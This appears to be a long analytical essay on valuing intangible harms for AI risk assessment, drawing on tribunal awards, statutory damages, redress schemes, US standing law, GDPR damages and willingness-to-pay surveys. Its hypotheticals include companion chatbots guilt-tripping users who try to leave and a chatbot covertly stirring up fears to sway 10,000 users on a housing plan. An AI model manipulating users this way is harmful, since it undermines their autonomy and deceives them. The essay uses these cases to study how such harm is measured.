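Some of these facts bear on how much a person suffered. Someone whom a chatbot falsely accuses of fraud will probably suffer less if the company retracts the claim the next day than if it refuses to for years. But Deeming's slowness in suing is weak evidence of how humiliated he was when a councillor passed on his complaint and his rugby club banned him. An assessor who used the $2,000 as the weight for that kind of exposure would be measuring his conduct as well as his injury.

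Failure to prove causation can reduce an award to nothing. In *Wise*, the tribunal found a breach of privacy but awarded no damages for emotional harm because the claimant could not link her stress to the breach.

*Hammond* is also far from typical. *Remedies awarded*, the Human Rights Review Tribunal's official list of its awards, shows that 19 people received damages for humiliation or injured feelings under privacy law between January 2024 and September 2026. The median was $10,000, and only one award exceeded $50,000. The list also shows four more privacy cases from those years in which the Tribunal declared a breach but awarded no damages. As with the American token dollar, the Tribunal recognised the wrong without putting a price on the distress.

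### Comparison cases in British Columbia

The human rights tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, compensates people for injury to "dignity, feelings, and self-respect" without fixed bands. It considers the nature of the discrimination, the person's vulnerability and the effect on them, then looks for similar cases.

A decision from August 2026 shows the method at work. Tishanna Allison came from Jamaica to pick cherries, on a permit that tied her to one employer. Over about seven weeks, the owner insulted Jamaican workers, berated her for hurting her back in a fall from a ladder, and ended her contract early. The BC Human Rights Tribunal's *Allison v. Krazy Cherry Fruit Company and others* (2026) places her between four earlier complainants:

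| Complainant | What happened | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Singh | Demoted after a back injury, with no especially egregious conduct | C$10,000 |
| Allison | Insulted over seven weeks, then dismissed while injured | C$20,000 |
| "Young Worker" | A Black girl of 13, wrongly accused of theft in her first job | C$25,000 |
| Ens | Racist, sexist and Islamophobic comments over four years, then dismissal | C$30,000 |
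| "Employee" | A slur about Iran, then two months of pressure to sign a statement that he was oversensitive | C$35,000 |

The girl's case is plausibly comparable to that of a Black teenager whom a shop's face-recognition system wrongly flags as a thief. Ens's mistreatment lasted four years, more than a hundred times as long as the girl's 11 days, but Ens received only a fifth more. The cases differ in other ways, but awards like these don't support a fixed price per day or per insult. They are a reason not to simply multiply the value of a small wrong by the number of times an AI system repeats it.

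Awards also depend on how a case is presented. Singh received the $10,000 he asked for. Allison, who had no lawyer, named no sum. The tribunal accepted that the impact on her was "very serious" but noted that she had offered less evidence and argument about it than the girl had. Someone with the same injury and a good lawyer might have received more.

Awards have also risen over time. From 2009 to 2019, 44% were C$5,000 or less and only two exceeded C$50,000, according to the BC Human Rights Tribunal's *Compensation for injury to dignity, feelings and self respect*. Later, a corrections officer who had suffered nine acts of discrimination, and retaliation when he complained, received C$176,000, then a provincial record (Fasken, *Million Dollar Judgement Includes British Columbia's Highest-Ever Award for Injury to Dignity*, 2022). In January 2026 a disabled tenant whose landlords had campaigned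 against her for nearly two years received C$60,000, according to CLAS, the legal organisation that represented her. People's sensitivity to humiliation presumably did not rise as much as the awards did, so an assessor should take comparison cases from the same few years.

One ruling set a sum for injury to a whole group. In February 2026 the tribunal ordered Barry Neufeld, a former school trustee, to pay C$750,000 over public statements it found discriminatory, six of which it classed as hate speech. The money is for LGBTQ members of the local teachers' association. Nobody knew how many there were, but the estimate ran from 5% to 16% of about 1,020 members (The Tyee, 2026). That is 51 to 163 people, who would each get between C$4,600 and C$14,700 if they shared the money equally. Neufeld's lawyer said he would challenge the ruling in court, according to The Canadian Press' *Former B.C. school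 trustee to challenge $750,000 penalty for anti-SOGI campaign* (2026). An AI system that demeans a group would raise the same problem, since the weight given to each person's injury depends on a headcount that may be uncertain by a factor of three.

### Sums fixed by statute

A legislature can fix a minimum sum, known as statutory damages, so that victims do not have to prove how much they suffered. Illinois did this in its Biometric Information Privacy Act, which covers fingerprints, face scans and similar data. A person can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual damages if those are higher.

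For years it was unclear whether violations were counted per person or per scan. The burger chain White Castle had its staff scan their fingerprints to access its computers, and a worker sued on behalf of up to 9,500 current and former employees. The company warned that damages could exceed $17 billion, or about $1.8 million per employee, if every scan counted. Business Law Today's *That's a Super-Sized Sack of Sliders* reports that the Illinois Supreme Court held that a new claim could arise with each scan, despite the potential damages.

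In 2024 the Illinois General Assembly amended *740 ILCS 14/20* so that a company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method commits a single violation, and that person can recover at most once. Even at $5,000 each, 9,500 workers could now claim no more than $47.5 million for the collection of their fingerprints.

A federal appeals court applied the BIPA amendment to pending cases in April 2026. One plaintiff, Reginald Clay, alleged about 1,500 scans, which would amount to $7.5 million in damages under the old count, according to Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*. Under the new count he could recover $5,000 for the same scans, a reduction by a factor of 1,500. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026) reports the court's reasoning that the amendment affected only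 the damages available, not the standards of liability.

Judges have sometimes made similar cuts. In *Texas v. American Blastfax* (2001), a federal law on unwanted calls and faxes set damages of $500 per violation, which would have come to more than $2.34 billion. The court found that inequitable and allowed seven cents per violation, as Crowell & Moring's *Ill. BIPA Rulings Highlight Safety Valve for Defendants* (2023) recounts. The original total implies about 4.7 million violations, so the award fell to roughly $330,000. The court chose seven cents to reach a tolerable total, so the amount is not evidence for the similar figure of ten cents that earlier examples assumed for a guilt trip.

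*California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (California Legislature, 2025) provides statutory damages for harms from companion chatbots. Anyone who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law focuses on transparency and the safety of young users, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. A chatbot that makes users feel guilty for saying goodbye would therefore probably not violate it, but failing to warn users that companion chatbots may be unsuitable for some minors would.

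Suppose an operator leaves out that warning for a year, and its million users each open the app 200 times. The damages then depend on what a court counts as one violation and on how many users can show an injury:

| One violation is | Every user recovers | 1% of users recover |
|---|---|---|
| A user who never saw the warning | $1 billion | $10 million |
| A session without the warning | $200 billion | $2 billion |

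The largest figure is 20,000 times the smallest, although both use the same amount of $1,000. California's section on damages lacks the per-person limit that Illinois added, so California courts may have to settle the same question. An assessor faces it too, because any severity weight needs a unit. A weight for "being deceived by a chatbot" could apply to each false statement, each conversation or each person, and only the per-person weight gives the same total when the chatbot repeats itself.

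The fixed sum itself is a poor severity weight because legislatures choose such amounts partly to make small claims worth bringing and to deter companies from breaking the law. A thousand dollars may be a sensible incentive to sue over a missing warning, even if its absence bothered the user very little.

### Redress for people harmed by automated systems

Governments have also had to compensate thousands of people at once after a computer system wrongly treated them as debtors or thieves. Much of the money in these schemes repays financial losses, so an assessor has to find the part, if any, that compensates for distress.

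The standard formula in the Dutch childcare benefits scheme returns money to families and adds a percentage for material damage. A separate item covers non-material damage, at €500 for each half-year between the first wrongful decision and the award of compensation. A family whose case lasted eight years gets 16 × €500, or €8,000, for non-material damage. If the total under the formula is less than €30,000, the state raises the payment to that amount, and families with larger losses can apply for more. Children of affected parents receive between €2,000 and €10,000, depending on their age.

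The half-yearly sum comes to about €2.74 a day. Dutch courts use the same rate to compensate people for legal proceedings that take too long, which suggests that the figure reflects a convention about delay more than a study of how false suspicion affects a family. Parents who were anxious receive the same amount as parents whose marriage broke down. The sum also doesn't account for the tax authority having treated some of them as suspects because of their nationality.

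In Britain, faulty accounting software called Horizon made money appear to be missing from Post Office branches. The Post Office pursued the people who ran the branches, and hundreds were convicted of crimes such as theft and false accounting. People whose convictions have been overturned can accept a fixed £600,000, and many others who had to make up false shortfalls can accept £75,000. Either group can ask for an individual assessment instead. Each fixed sum settles the whole claim, including lost earnings, money wrongly repaid, damaged reputation and distress. Convicted branch managers usually lost far more income, so the eight-to-one ratio doesn't measure how much worse a wrongful conviction feels than a false debt.

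Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income across the year, which produced false debts for anyone whose earnings varied. The government refunded more than A$700 million. A class action settled in 2020 added A$112 million, including legal costs, or about A$280 each for roughly 400,000 people. Claimants' shares depended on how much they had paid and how long they had been without the money, so the payment worked much like interest on a loan. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, an average of nearly A$1,200 each, after evidence emerged that officials had known of the scheme's legal problems. This second payment is closer to compensation for the wrong itself, but like any settlement it is not a precise measure of harm.

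Of these schemes, only the Dutch one gives a separate rate for distress, and it is based on time. Families received €1,000 a year. That figure could serve as a rough check on an assessor's estimate for an AI system that falsely flags people for fraud. An assessor who valued a year under false suspicion at €10 or €100,000 would have reason to reconsider.

### Inferring weights from past awards

Where a court has decided hundreds of cases without a schedule, an assessor can try to work one out by regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each fact adds to the result when the others stay the same. Because awards tend to differ by multiples, researchers often use the logarithm of the sum:

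log(award) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + error

Each x codes a fact about the case, such as 1 if the state detained the person and 0 if not. Each b is an estimate of that fact's effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that the basic award is €2,000, detention triples it, and lasting damage to health multiplies it by 1.5. The model then predicts €9,000 for a detained person with lasting damage (2,000 × 3 × 1.5). An assessor wants the multipliers because they put harms on a cardinal scale.

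In *Measuring Violations of Human Rights* (2016), Altwicker-Hámori, Altwicker and Peters used regression to study the sums that the European Court of Human Rights awards for non-pecuniary damage. The court is a promising source because it hears complaints ranging from torture to slow trials and makes all its awards in one currency. But it takes local economic circumstances into account, so the same humiliation can bring different sums in different countries. If a regression leaves out the country, differences in income could look like differences in severity. In some cases the court decides that finding a violation is satisfaction enough and awards nothing. These zero awards have no logarithm, and dropping them would overstate the typical award for a violation.

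A model based only on the type of breach would miss much of the variation in New Zealand's awards. In 2024 the tribunal compensated seven people because an organisation had mishandled a request for their own personal information. The model would predict the same figure for all seven, but the awards ranged from NZ$2,000 to NZ$50,000. Two of the seven, Ms and Mr Cunliffe, sued the same school board over the same kind of failure and received NZ$15,000 and NZ$10,000. To explain such gaps, a researcher has to code how badly each person was affected, usually from the written decision. But the tribunal may have described the suffering more vividly in cases where it had already settled on a large sum. The regression would then partly explain the award by a description that the award had influenced.

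Even a regression that fits well shows only what judges respond to. If late apologies raise awards, the model will give them weight, whether or not they made the victim feel worse.

### Consistency and measurement

The judges who designed the Vento bands wrote that "translating hurt feelings into hard currency is bound to be an artificial exercise" and quoted a Canadian judge who said such awards must be "arbitrary or conventional". They wanted similar cases to get similar sums, which they regarded as part of justice, and did not claim to have measured anything. The bands supply the common reference point that American jurors lack, and would do so equally well if every figure were doubled.

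Comparing schedules is one way to test whether award bands measure harm or only reflect convention. If they measured harm, their proportions should be similar wherever judges draw them. In Britain, the threshold for the most serious cases is three times the threshold for serious ones (£37,700 against £12,600). In New Zealand, it is five times as high ($50,000 against $10,000). The two tribunals may mean different things by "serious", so the mismatch is not conclusive. Bands also differ within New Zealand. A 2017 note by the law firm Buddle Findlay put the middle of the middle band at about $20,000 for hurt and humiliation in employment cases and $30,000 in privacy and human rights cases, though the firm cautioned that the bands may not be directly comparable.

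Inflation adjustments have raised every boundary in Britain's Vento bands to about two and a half times its 2002 level, so the bands' relative weights are still the ones that three judges chose in a single case.

The order of harms within each schedule deserves more trust. Tribunals in all three countries give more for sustained campaigns than for most isolated slights, and more when the victim was vulnerable or dependent on the wrongdoer. No schedule has a band for guilt-tripping by a chatbot, but an assessor could reasonably apply the same ranking to AI, placing a companion app that manipulates a lonely teenager for months above a hiring tool that rejects an adult once. The bands also suggest that a grave indignity is tens of times worse than a minor one, not thousands, at least among cases that someone thought worth bringing to a tribunal.

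## When courts count an intangible injury at all

Before a tribunal awards £1,300 or C$20,000 for injured feelings, it must accept that the law protects people against that kind of injury. Many claims fail at that first step. US federal courts turn away people whose intangible injuries are not similar enough to those courts heard in the past. EU data protection law counts even slight distress as an injury if the person can prove it. Risk assessors make a comparable choice when they decide which messages or users to include in a count of harms.

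### Standing in US federal courts

The US Constitution gives federal courts power over "cases" and "controversies". Judges have interpreted those words to require standing, which means that anyone who sues must show that they suffered a concrete injury, that the defendant caused it, and that a court could remedy it. Physical injuries and financial losses are plainly concrete. Intangible injuries can be concrete too, but the person suing has to argue that theirs is. State courts can set looser rules, so a claim that fails in federal court may still succeed in state court.

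In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), a man sued a "people search engine" for publishing inaccurate details about him. A federal credit reporting law gave him the right to sue, and an appeals court thought that was enough because the violation concerned him personally. The Supreme Court sent the case back. Hua (2026) explains in *How Close Is Close Enough* that the justices wanted the lower court to ask whether the injury was "real" as well as personal. For an intangible injury, judges should consider what Congress thought and whether the harm has a "close relationship" to one that has traditionally been grounds for a lawsuit in English or American courts.

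Five years later, the US Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) made resemblance to historically recognized harms the main test. TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, had marked people as a "potential match" if their names resembled those on a Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. Sergio Ramirez learned he had been flagged when a dealer refused to sell him a car. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same misleading alert.

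During the period the case covered, TransUnion sent reports on 1,853 of these people to other businesses, while the alerts on the remaining 6,332 stayed in its files. The justices voted five to four to let only the 1,853 seek damages over the inaccurate files. The majority compared the injury to defamation, which requires the defendant to communicate the statement to someone other than its subject. It held that calling someone a possible terrorist in a report to a business was close enough to defamation, even though "potential match" was misleading and not strictly false. It likened an alert that stayed in the database to a defamatory letter that its author leaves in a desk drawer.

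TransUnion had been equally careless with everyone in the group, so an assessor who counts cases by the company's conduct would record 8,185. An assessor who follows the majority would record 1,853.

### Risk of future harm

The 6,332 people also argued that TransUnion might have sent out their reports later. According to Wilson's *What Now?*, the majority replied that they had not shown this was likely enough. The Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation, summarises the ruling as holding that a mere risk of future harm does not establish standing. The majority left room for people who face a serious and imminent risk of harm to ask for an order preventing it. But it doubted that people suing for damages could have been injured by a risk they did not know about.

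Courts apply similar reasoning to physical danger. In July 2026, a federal appeals court dismissed a class action over an allegedly defective gun because the named plaintiff's own gun had never malfunctioned, according to the law blog Inside Class Actions. By analogy, someone who uses a chatbot that could manipulate them, but never has, would probably lack standing.

A risk assessor cannot adopt this rule, because the assessor has to estimate harm before it happens. In TransUnion, about 22.6% of the 8,185 people in the group had their reports sent out. If each disclosure did a hypothetical $1,000 of harm, an assessor who knew the disclosure rate in advance would put the expected harm at $226 per person, or about $1.85 million in total. After the event, the total is the same, but all of it falls on the 1,853 people whose reports went out. Adding the earlier risk to the later disclosures would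 count the same harm twice. Worry about the risk would be a separate harm, but only for people who knew about the alert.

### Matching the elements or the kind of harm

Lower courts disagree about how closely a new injury must resemble an old one. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, compares them element by element. In *Hunstein* (2022), a debt collector passed a man's details to an outside mailing company. The nearest old tort was public disclosure of private facts, which requires publicity. The man had no standing because sending his details to one contractor did not meet that requirement.

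The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, asks only whether the new harm is the same kind as the harm the old tort guards against, not whether every element of that tort is met. In *Barclift v. Keystone Credit Services* (2024), another debt collector had used a mailing company. The judges identified the tort's harm as humiliation from having private facts made public. Barclift lost too, because someone whose details go no further than a mailing company is unlikely to suffer that humiliation.

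The two tests could still give different results for AI. Suppose Congress let people sue over manipulative chatbot messages, and a user felt real but moderate distress when a companion app begged them to stay. The long-established tort of intentional infliction of emotional distress requires outrageous conduct and severe distress. The user's claim would fail an element-by-element comparison on severity alone. Under the other test, it might pass because moderate distress is the same kind of harm as severe distress.

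Wilson sees a spectrum of approaches between the two and wants the Supreme Court to settle on something close to the Third Circuit's. A judge would first identify the harm that the old tort protects against, then ask whether the harm in the case is similar in kind. The choice of tort would still matter a great deal. If a judge compared manipulation with fraud, the user would have no financial loss to point to, whereas a comparison with a tort about distress would at least address what happened.

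In *Popa v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim without choosing between the tests. Ashley Popa had browsed a pet supplies website that used Clarity, a Microsoft tool that records visitors' clicks, scrolling and mouse movements so the site's owner can replay the visit. She compared the recording to two privacy torts, both of which require something "highly offensive" to a reasonable person. But she identified nothing embarrassing or private in it, and the tool had hidden her street number and zip code. The judges thought the tracking resembled a shop clerk watching which aisles were popular. They contrasted it with a standard example of intrusion, in which a man spends two weeks photographing a neighbour's bedroom through a telescope.

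Judges have since rejected claims over more sensitive information. Inside Class Actions describes three rulings from 2026:

| Case | What the plaintiffs alleged | Why the claim failed |
|---|---|---|
| *Maghoney v. Dotdash Meredith*, February | A publisher disclosed health-related search terms | Nothing in the terms tied them to the plaintiff's own medical history |
| *Timothee v. Meta Platforms*, April | Food bank websites sent Meta users' addresses and their intention to seek food aid | No plausible concrete injury, and users had consented |
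| *Cobbs v. PetMed Express*, July | A breach of privacy | Evidence showed the plaintiffs' "utter disregard" for the supposedly private information |

*Maghoney* applied *Popa* directly, and *Timothee* came from a court in the same circuit. *Cobbs*, a Florida case, is the easiest of the three to defend because the judge had evidence that the plaintiffs did not care about the information. In *Timothee*, some plaintiffs said the websites had also passed on details of their disability or financial hardship. Many people would find it humiliating for an advertising company to learn that they could not afford food, so the result is a poor measure of how bad the experience was. The judge allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint.

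### Arguments for and against the filter

The main argument for a strict standing rule is that a company that breaks a rule without hurting anyone in particular has wronged the public, and enforcing the law for the public is the executive branch's job. Unlike the head of that branch, private plaintiffs don't answer to voters, and they may sue mainly for the money, especially where a statute fixes a sum for every violation. If Congress could create standing just by creating a right to sue, it could let anyone enforce the law for the public. The majority in *TransUnion* accepted that Congress can give legal force to harms that already exist, but held that it cannot "enact an injury into existence".

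Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by three liberal justices, dissented. He argued that courts had historically heard claims over violations of private rights without requiring further harm. On this view, the duty to keep someone's credit file accurate is owed to that person, so a breach wrongs that person and not only the public. The 6,332 would then have had as much right to sue as the others.

Another objection is that new harms may have no old equivalent. Hua points out that a strict reading of *TransUnion* would in effect close federal courts to any new right. In an argument she also describes, the privacy scholars Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove say that judges look for a sizeable injury to one individual, preferably physical or financial and immediate. But many privacy violations do a little harm to many people, or expose them to harms that nobody can yet identify. They can also restrict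 people's autonomy and self-expression, which matters to society as well as to each person. The companion apps' guilt-tripping farewells fit this description closely, because each is slight but there are very many of them.

*TransUnion* has changed outcomes less than its critics feared. Hua coded more than 570 data privacy cases from 2018 to 2024, all brought under statutes that let individuals sue. Judges found a concrete injury in 63% of cases before the ruling and 57% after it. The fall may understate the ruling's effect, because lawyers could have stopped bringing the weakest cases or taken them to state courts. Success also varied with the circuit, the statute and the old tort to which the plaintiff compared the injury. An assessor who used court rulings to decide what counts as harm would therefore let geography and legal strategy affect the answer.

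The argument about enforcement gives assessors no reason to leave a harm out, because an assessor who counts unnoticed manipulation is not suing anyone or taking power from the president. The concern about claims without injury is more relevant, since a breach of a rule can leave people entirely unaffected. If a companion app lacks a required label and every user already knows the information it would have contained, a compliance officer should record the breach, but an assessor seems to have no harm to add to the total.

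### Proven feelings under EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also separates the breach from the harm, but it accepts far more kinds of harm. Under Article 82, a person can claim compensation for "material or non-material damage", but must prove a breach of the regulation, damage, and a causal link between the two. The damage need not resemble harms from earlier cases or reach a minimum level of seriousness.

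In *IP v Quirin Privatbank AG* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, a man had applied for a job at a German bank through a professional networking site. A bank employee meant to tell him that the bank could not meet his salary expectations, but sent the message to one of the applicant's former colleagues, who forwarded it to him. The applicant said he was worried that a possible competitor now had private information about him, and humiliated that this person knew he had failed in a salary negotiation.

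A court in Darmstadt awarded the applicant €1,000. An appeals court in Frankfurt overturned the award, reasoning that even if he felt humiliated, such humiliation did not count as non-material damage. The EU judges ruled that fear and annoyance can be non-material damage, even though they are part of everyday life, but that the applicant must show that he had such feelings and that the breach caused them. German courts then had to decide whether he had shown this.

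The judges also held that compensation must reflect the damage alone, so a court cannot raise the sum because the company acted deliberately or lower it because the company was only slightly careless. A small sum is acceptable for a small injury, and an apology is sometimes enough, as long as it makes up for the damage in full. In principle, this makes Article 82 awards better evidence of how severe an injury was than American punitive damages.

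*Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC*, a March 2026 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a compensation claim against a family-run optician in Germany. TC, who lived in Austria, signed up for the optician's newsletter and asked thirteen days later what personal data it held on him. The optician refused, and he demanded at least €1,000. The optician said that he systematically subscribed to newsletters to claim compensation when companies mishandled his requests for personal data.

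The judges confirmed that losing control of one's data, or being left uncertain whether a company has processed it, can be non-material damage. But the person must actually have suffered that damage, and a fear of future misuse must be well founded. A claimant also gets nothing if his own conduct was the main cause of the damage, for instance by handing over his data in order to create a claim. The judges awarded no money and left the German court to decide whether TC had acted abusively. Like the American filter, these conditions screen out claims without injury, but they depend on the facts about the particular claimant rather than on finding an old tort.

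### Whether losing control is harm or only causes it

German courts have disagreed about whether a person who loses control of their data must also feel distress to count as injured. The dispute over process harm is similar, since it also concerns whether something done to a person counts as a harm even if it causes no distress.

The leading case began after outsiders collected users' data from Facebook. 2B Advice's *Facebook scraping* (2024) recounts that a court in Bonn awarded one user €250, but an appeals court in Cologne awarded nothing because the user had suffered no psychological effect beyond the loss of control over the data. In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the loss of control was itself damage and considered €100 appropriate, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024). The firm adds that control must actually have been lost, so there may be no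 damage if a company leaves data on an unsecured server and nobody downloads it.

The same court went further in November 2025, in a case about a music streaming service whose users' names and email addresses had appeared for sale on the darknet. The claimant's email address had already leaked in earlier incidents. The judges held that each new leak made the loss of control worse, so earlier leaks could reduce the compensation but not rule out damage.

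The law firm Clyde & Co rejects this reasoning in *GDPR damages after darknet publication* (2026). It argues that nobody can lose control of the same data twice, and that the EU judges describe loss of control as something that can cause damage, not as damage in itself. The lawyers Allnutt and Becker side with the German court in *GDPR damages for loss of control in the EU* (2026). They note that if loss of control only caused damage, some further injury would have to come between losing control and suffering tangible consequences, and it is unclear what that injury would be. They also read *Brillen Rottler* as supporting the German view. A court in Erfurt had put the question directly to the EU judges, but that case ended in February 2026 without an answer.

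Some lower courts remain stricter. In March 2026, a German appeals court refused damages to someone who had received marketing messages despite objecting to them. Freshfields (2026) reports that the judges saw no loss of control where data was already public or misuse was not a realistic risk.

The difference can greatly change a risk assessment's estimate. Suppose a leak affects a million people, and 2% of them could prove that it distressed them. At €100 each, the total is €100 million if losing control of their data counts as harm, and €2 million if only the distress counts.

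### What the European awards add up to

Judges have also compensated people when EU institutions broke the separate data protection rules that apply to them. Thomas Bindl used a "Sign in with Facebook" link to register for an event on a European Commission website, and the link sent his internet address to Meta in the United States. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The General Court orders the Commission to pay damages to a visitor* (2025) describes his injury as "some uncertainty" about what was happening to his data. He received €400. The judges rejected a further claim for €800 over the Commission's handling of his request for information, and he appealed in March 2025 to obtain that sum, according to the Court's *Appeal brought by Mr Thomas Bindl* (2025).

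The same court awarded a scientist €50,000 in October 2025 because a press release from the EU's anti-fraud office included personal information about her. Latham & Watkins' *GCEU Awards €50,000 in Non‑Material Damages for Unlawful OLAF Data Disclosure* reports that the judges found a serious breach of privacy.

| Case | Intangible injury | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook data collection | Loss of control over profile data | €250, then nothing, then €100 suggested |
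| *Quirin Privatbank* | Worry and humiliation over a misdirected message | €1,000, then nothing; EU ruling set no sum |
| *Brillen Rottler* | Loss of control and uncertainty | At least €1,000 claimed; EU ruling awarded nothing |
| *Bindl* | Uncertainty about a data transfer | €400 awarded |
| *OC v Commission* | Disclosure of personal information in a press release | €50,000 awarded |

Public exposure by an anti-fraud office plausibly deserves a far larger award than an internet address sent to Meta, but the ratio of 125 between the two awards is less reliable. Bindl received exactly what he had asked for, so the €400 may reflect his modest request more than how much the uncertainty troubled him. The €100 is also an uncertain measure of harm. According to Clyde & Co, the German judges doubted that single-digit sums would give the right to compensation any real effect, so the €100, like the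 minimum in the Vento bands, may partly serve to keep that right meaningful.

### A rule for what enters the count

A standing rule decides which disputes a judge may hear and does not measure harm. The majority in *TransUnion* wrote that an undisclosed error "causes no concrete harm", but its test for "concrete" was whether courts had traditionally heard similar claims. The ruling therefore does not justify an assessor entering zero harm for the 6,332 class members whose errors were not disclosed.

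An evaluation still needs its own written rule for what qualifies as a case before anyone can count cases. The rule should be separate from the severity weight so that it does not exclude mild but frequent harms such as guilt trips.

European law offers a better model here than American law. It sets no minimum level of seriousness, so courts count slight injuries and can award small sums for them. An assessor could likewise count mild manipulation and give it a low weight. The difficulty is to avoid counting every trivial annoyance. Arpalı proposes in *Judicial Uncertainties and Current Issues in the Compensation of Non-Material Damages* that a claimant should first identify which protected interest the breach affected, then give case-specific reasons why the effect differs from the ordinary worries of life.

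A coding guide for chatbot conversations could borrow both steps. For a manipulative farewell, the interest would be the user's freedom to end a conversation. The specific reason might be that the user had already said goodbye twice, or that the chatbot brought up loneliness the user had confided to it. A bland "Leaving already?" would probably not qualify.

### What each rule admits when nobody notices

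Suppose a company has its chatbot covertly try to turn 10,000 users against a local housing plan by stirring up unfounded fears. Comparison with a control group shows that 3,000 of them changed their minds because of it. Nobody notices until a newspaper reveals the scheme a year later, when 200 users can show that the news left them angry or humiliated.

| A person enters the count if | Before the newspaper report | After it |
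|---|---|---|
| The chatbot manipulated them | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| The manipulation changed their view | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| They can prove that it caused negative feelings | 0 | 200 |
| Their harm is the same kind as in an old tort | Probably 0 | Up to 200 |
| Their case has every element of an old tort | Probably 0 | Probably 0 |

The top row counts process harm and is the only row an assessor could fill in from transcripts alone. The next row follows the German cases, in which an unsecured server causes no loss of control until someone takes the data. By analogy, a scare story that a user ignores would not count. This row also covers more than outcome harm, because some of the 3,000 may have ended up with a view that suits their interests.

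The third row follows the European approach to negative feelings. Article 82 itself would apply only if the company had also breached data protection law, for example by using information about users' fears without a lawful basis. The last two rows follow the American approaches and assume that a statute gave users a right to sue. The figures in those two rows are guesses because judges could compare the scheme with several different torts.

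Under the rule based on feelings, the count depends on whether the newspaper reports the manipulation. A company that hides its manipulation well is counted as causing no harm. If a journalist exposes it, the count rises to 200 victims, as if the reporting had harmed them. The feelings are real and belong in the assessment, but a developer who used this rule alone would score better by concealing manipulation than by reducing it.

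European courts have a partial remedy for hidden facts. Arpalı notes that the company usually holds the logs and technical records a claimant would need, and that German courts can require a defendant to investigate and respond in detail when the claimant has no access to the facts. A similar rule for AI would make developers search their own transcripts for manipulation instead of waiting for users to report it. That would fill in the top row of the table, but the second row would still need an experiment, because a transcript seldom shows what the user would have believed without the manipulation.

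An assessor can report the 10,000, the 3,000 and the 200 separately and give each a weight, but the three figures overlap. If the chatbot manipulated someone who then changed their mind and later felt humiliated, that person appears in all three. The weight for a changed view should therefore cover only the harm beyond the manipulation itself, and the weight for humiliation should cover only the distress. An assessor who believes that unnoticed manipulation does no harm can set the first weight to zero, and readers can see and dispute that choice.

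## Asking people what they would pay or accept

Researchers can estimate what avoiding a harm is worth to people by describing it to a sample of them and asking them to choose or name prices. Economists call this method stated preference and use it to value things that have no market. It can cover any harm, whereas courts put a price only on harms that someone sues over. Surveys can measure willingness to pay (WTP), which is the most a person would give up to avoid a harm, or willingness to accept (WTA), which is the least they would take to put up with it.

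Either figure could serve as a severity weight on a cardinal scale, but economists have argued for decades about whether such answers measure anything.

### Asking for a price

In contingent valuation, an interviewer asks people directly for a price. *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) describes its use for environmental damage. The interviewer describes the damage and a hypothetical government programme that would prevent it. The interviewer then asks for the most the person would pay, works through a series of prices, or names one price and asks for a yes-or-no vote, as in a referendum.

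In the voting version, different groups see different prices. Suppose, with invented figures, that a survey proposes a yearly charge to fund inspectors who would stop companion apps from guilt-tripping users:

| Yearly charge | $1 | $5 | $10 | $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 80% | 60% | 30% | 10% |

The median person would pay between $5 and $10. For a cautious estimate of the mean, the researcher counts each person at the highest offered price they would pay. About 20% would pay $1 but not $5, 30% would pay $5 but not $10, 20% would pay $10 but not $20, and 10% would pay $20. The mean is therefore at least (0.2 × 1) + (0.3 × 5) + (0.2 × 10) + (0.1 × 20), or $5.70.

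Economists have used the method most for losses that don't show up in anyone's spending, such as damage to a coast that most people will never visit. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, a survey for the state estimated that the American public would pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill. *Contingent Valuation* (Carson 2012) contrasts this with another team's estimate of $4 million for lost recreation. Without the survey, the public's concern for the coast would have been given no value, just as many AI risk assessments give no value to users' dignity.

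### Inferring a price from choices

In a discrete choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between options that differ in several ways, including price. The researcher then uses their choices to estimate how much money each feature is worth to them.

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, used this method to value privacy. In June 2026, 1,999 American adults who used AI assistants took an online survey. Each chose six times between two hypothetical subscription plans or neither. The plans differed in monthly price, whether people reviewed the user's conversations, whether the company trained its model on those conversations, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou based the scenarios on tasks each participant already used AI for.

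The model behind the estimates, called a conditional logit, assigns each plan a utility, which is a score for how attractive it is:

V = (β₁ × no human review) + (β₂ × no sponsored answers) + (β₃ × no training use) + (β_price × price)

Here each protection equals 1 if the plan includes it and 0 if not. Each β, or coefficient, states how much a feature adds to the score. The price coefficient is negative because people prefer cheaper plans. The model also allows for random influences on each choice, so the better plan doesn't always win. The probability of choosing plan A over plan B is:

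P(A) = e^(V_A) ÷ (e^(V_A) + e^(V_B))

To find what a protection is worth, the researcher asks what price rise would exactly cancel its appeal. That happens when β_feature + (β_price × price rise) = 0, so:

WTP = −β_feature ÷ β_price

Suppose the price coefficient is −0.04 per dollar and the coefficient for no human review is 0.448 (both chosen here to reproduce Zou's result). WTP for no human review is then −0.448 ÷ −0.04, or $11.20 a month. If two plans were otherwise identical and equally priced, the model predicts that 61% of people would choose the one without human review. If that plan cost $11.20 a month more, the split would be 50–50.

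| Protection | Value per month | Rise in the chance of choosing the plan | Choices in which it was the main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | $11.20 | 11.6 points | 29% |
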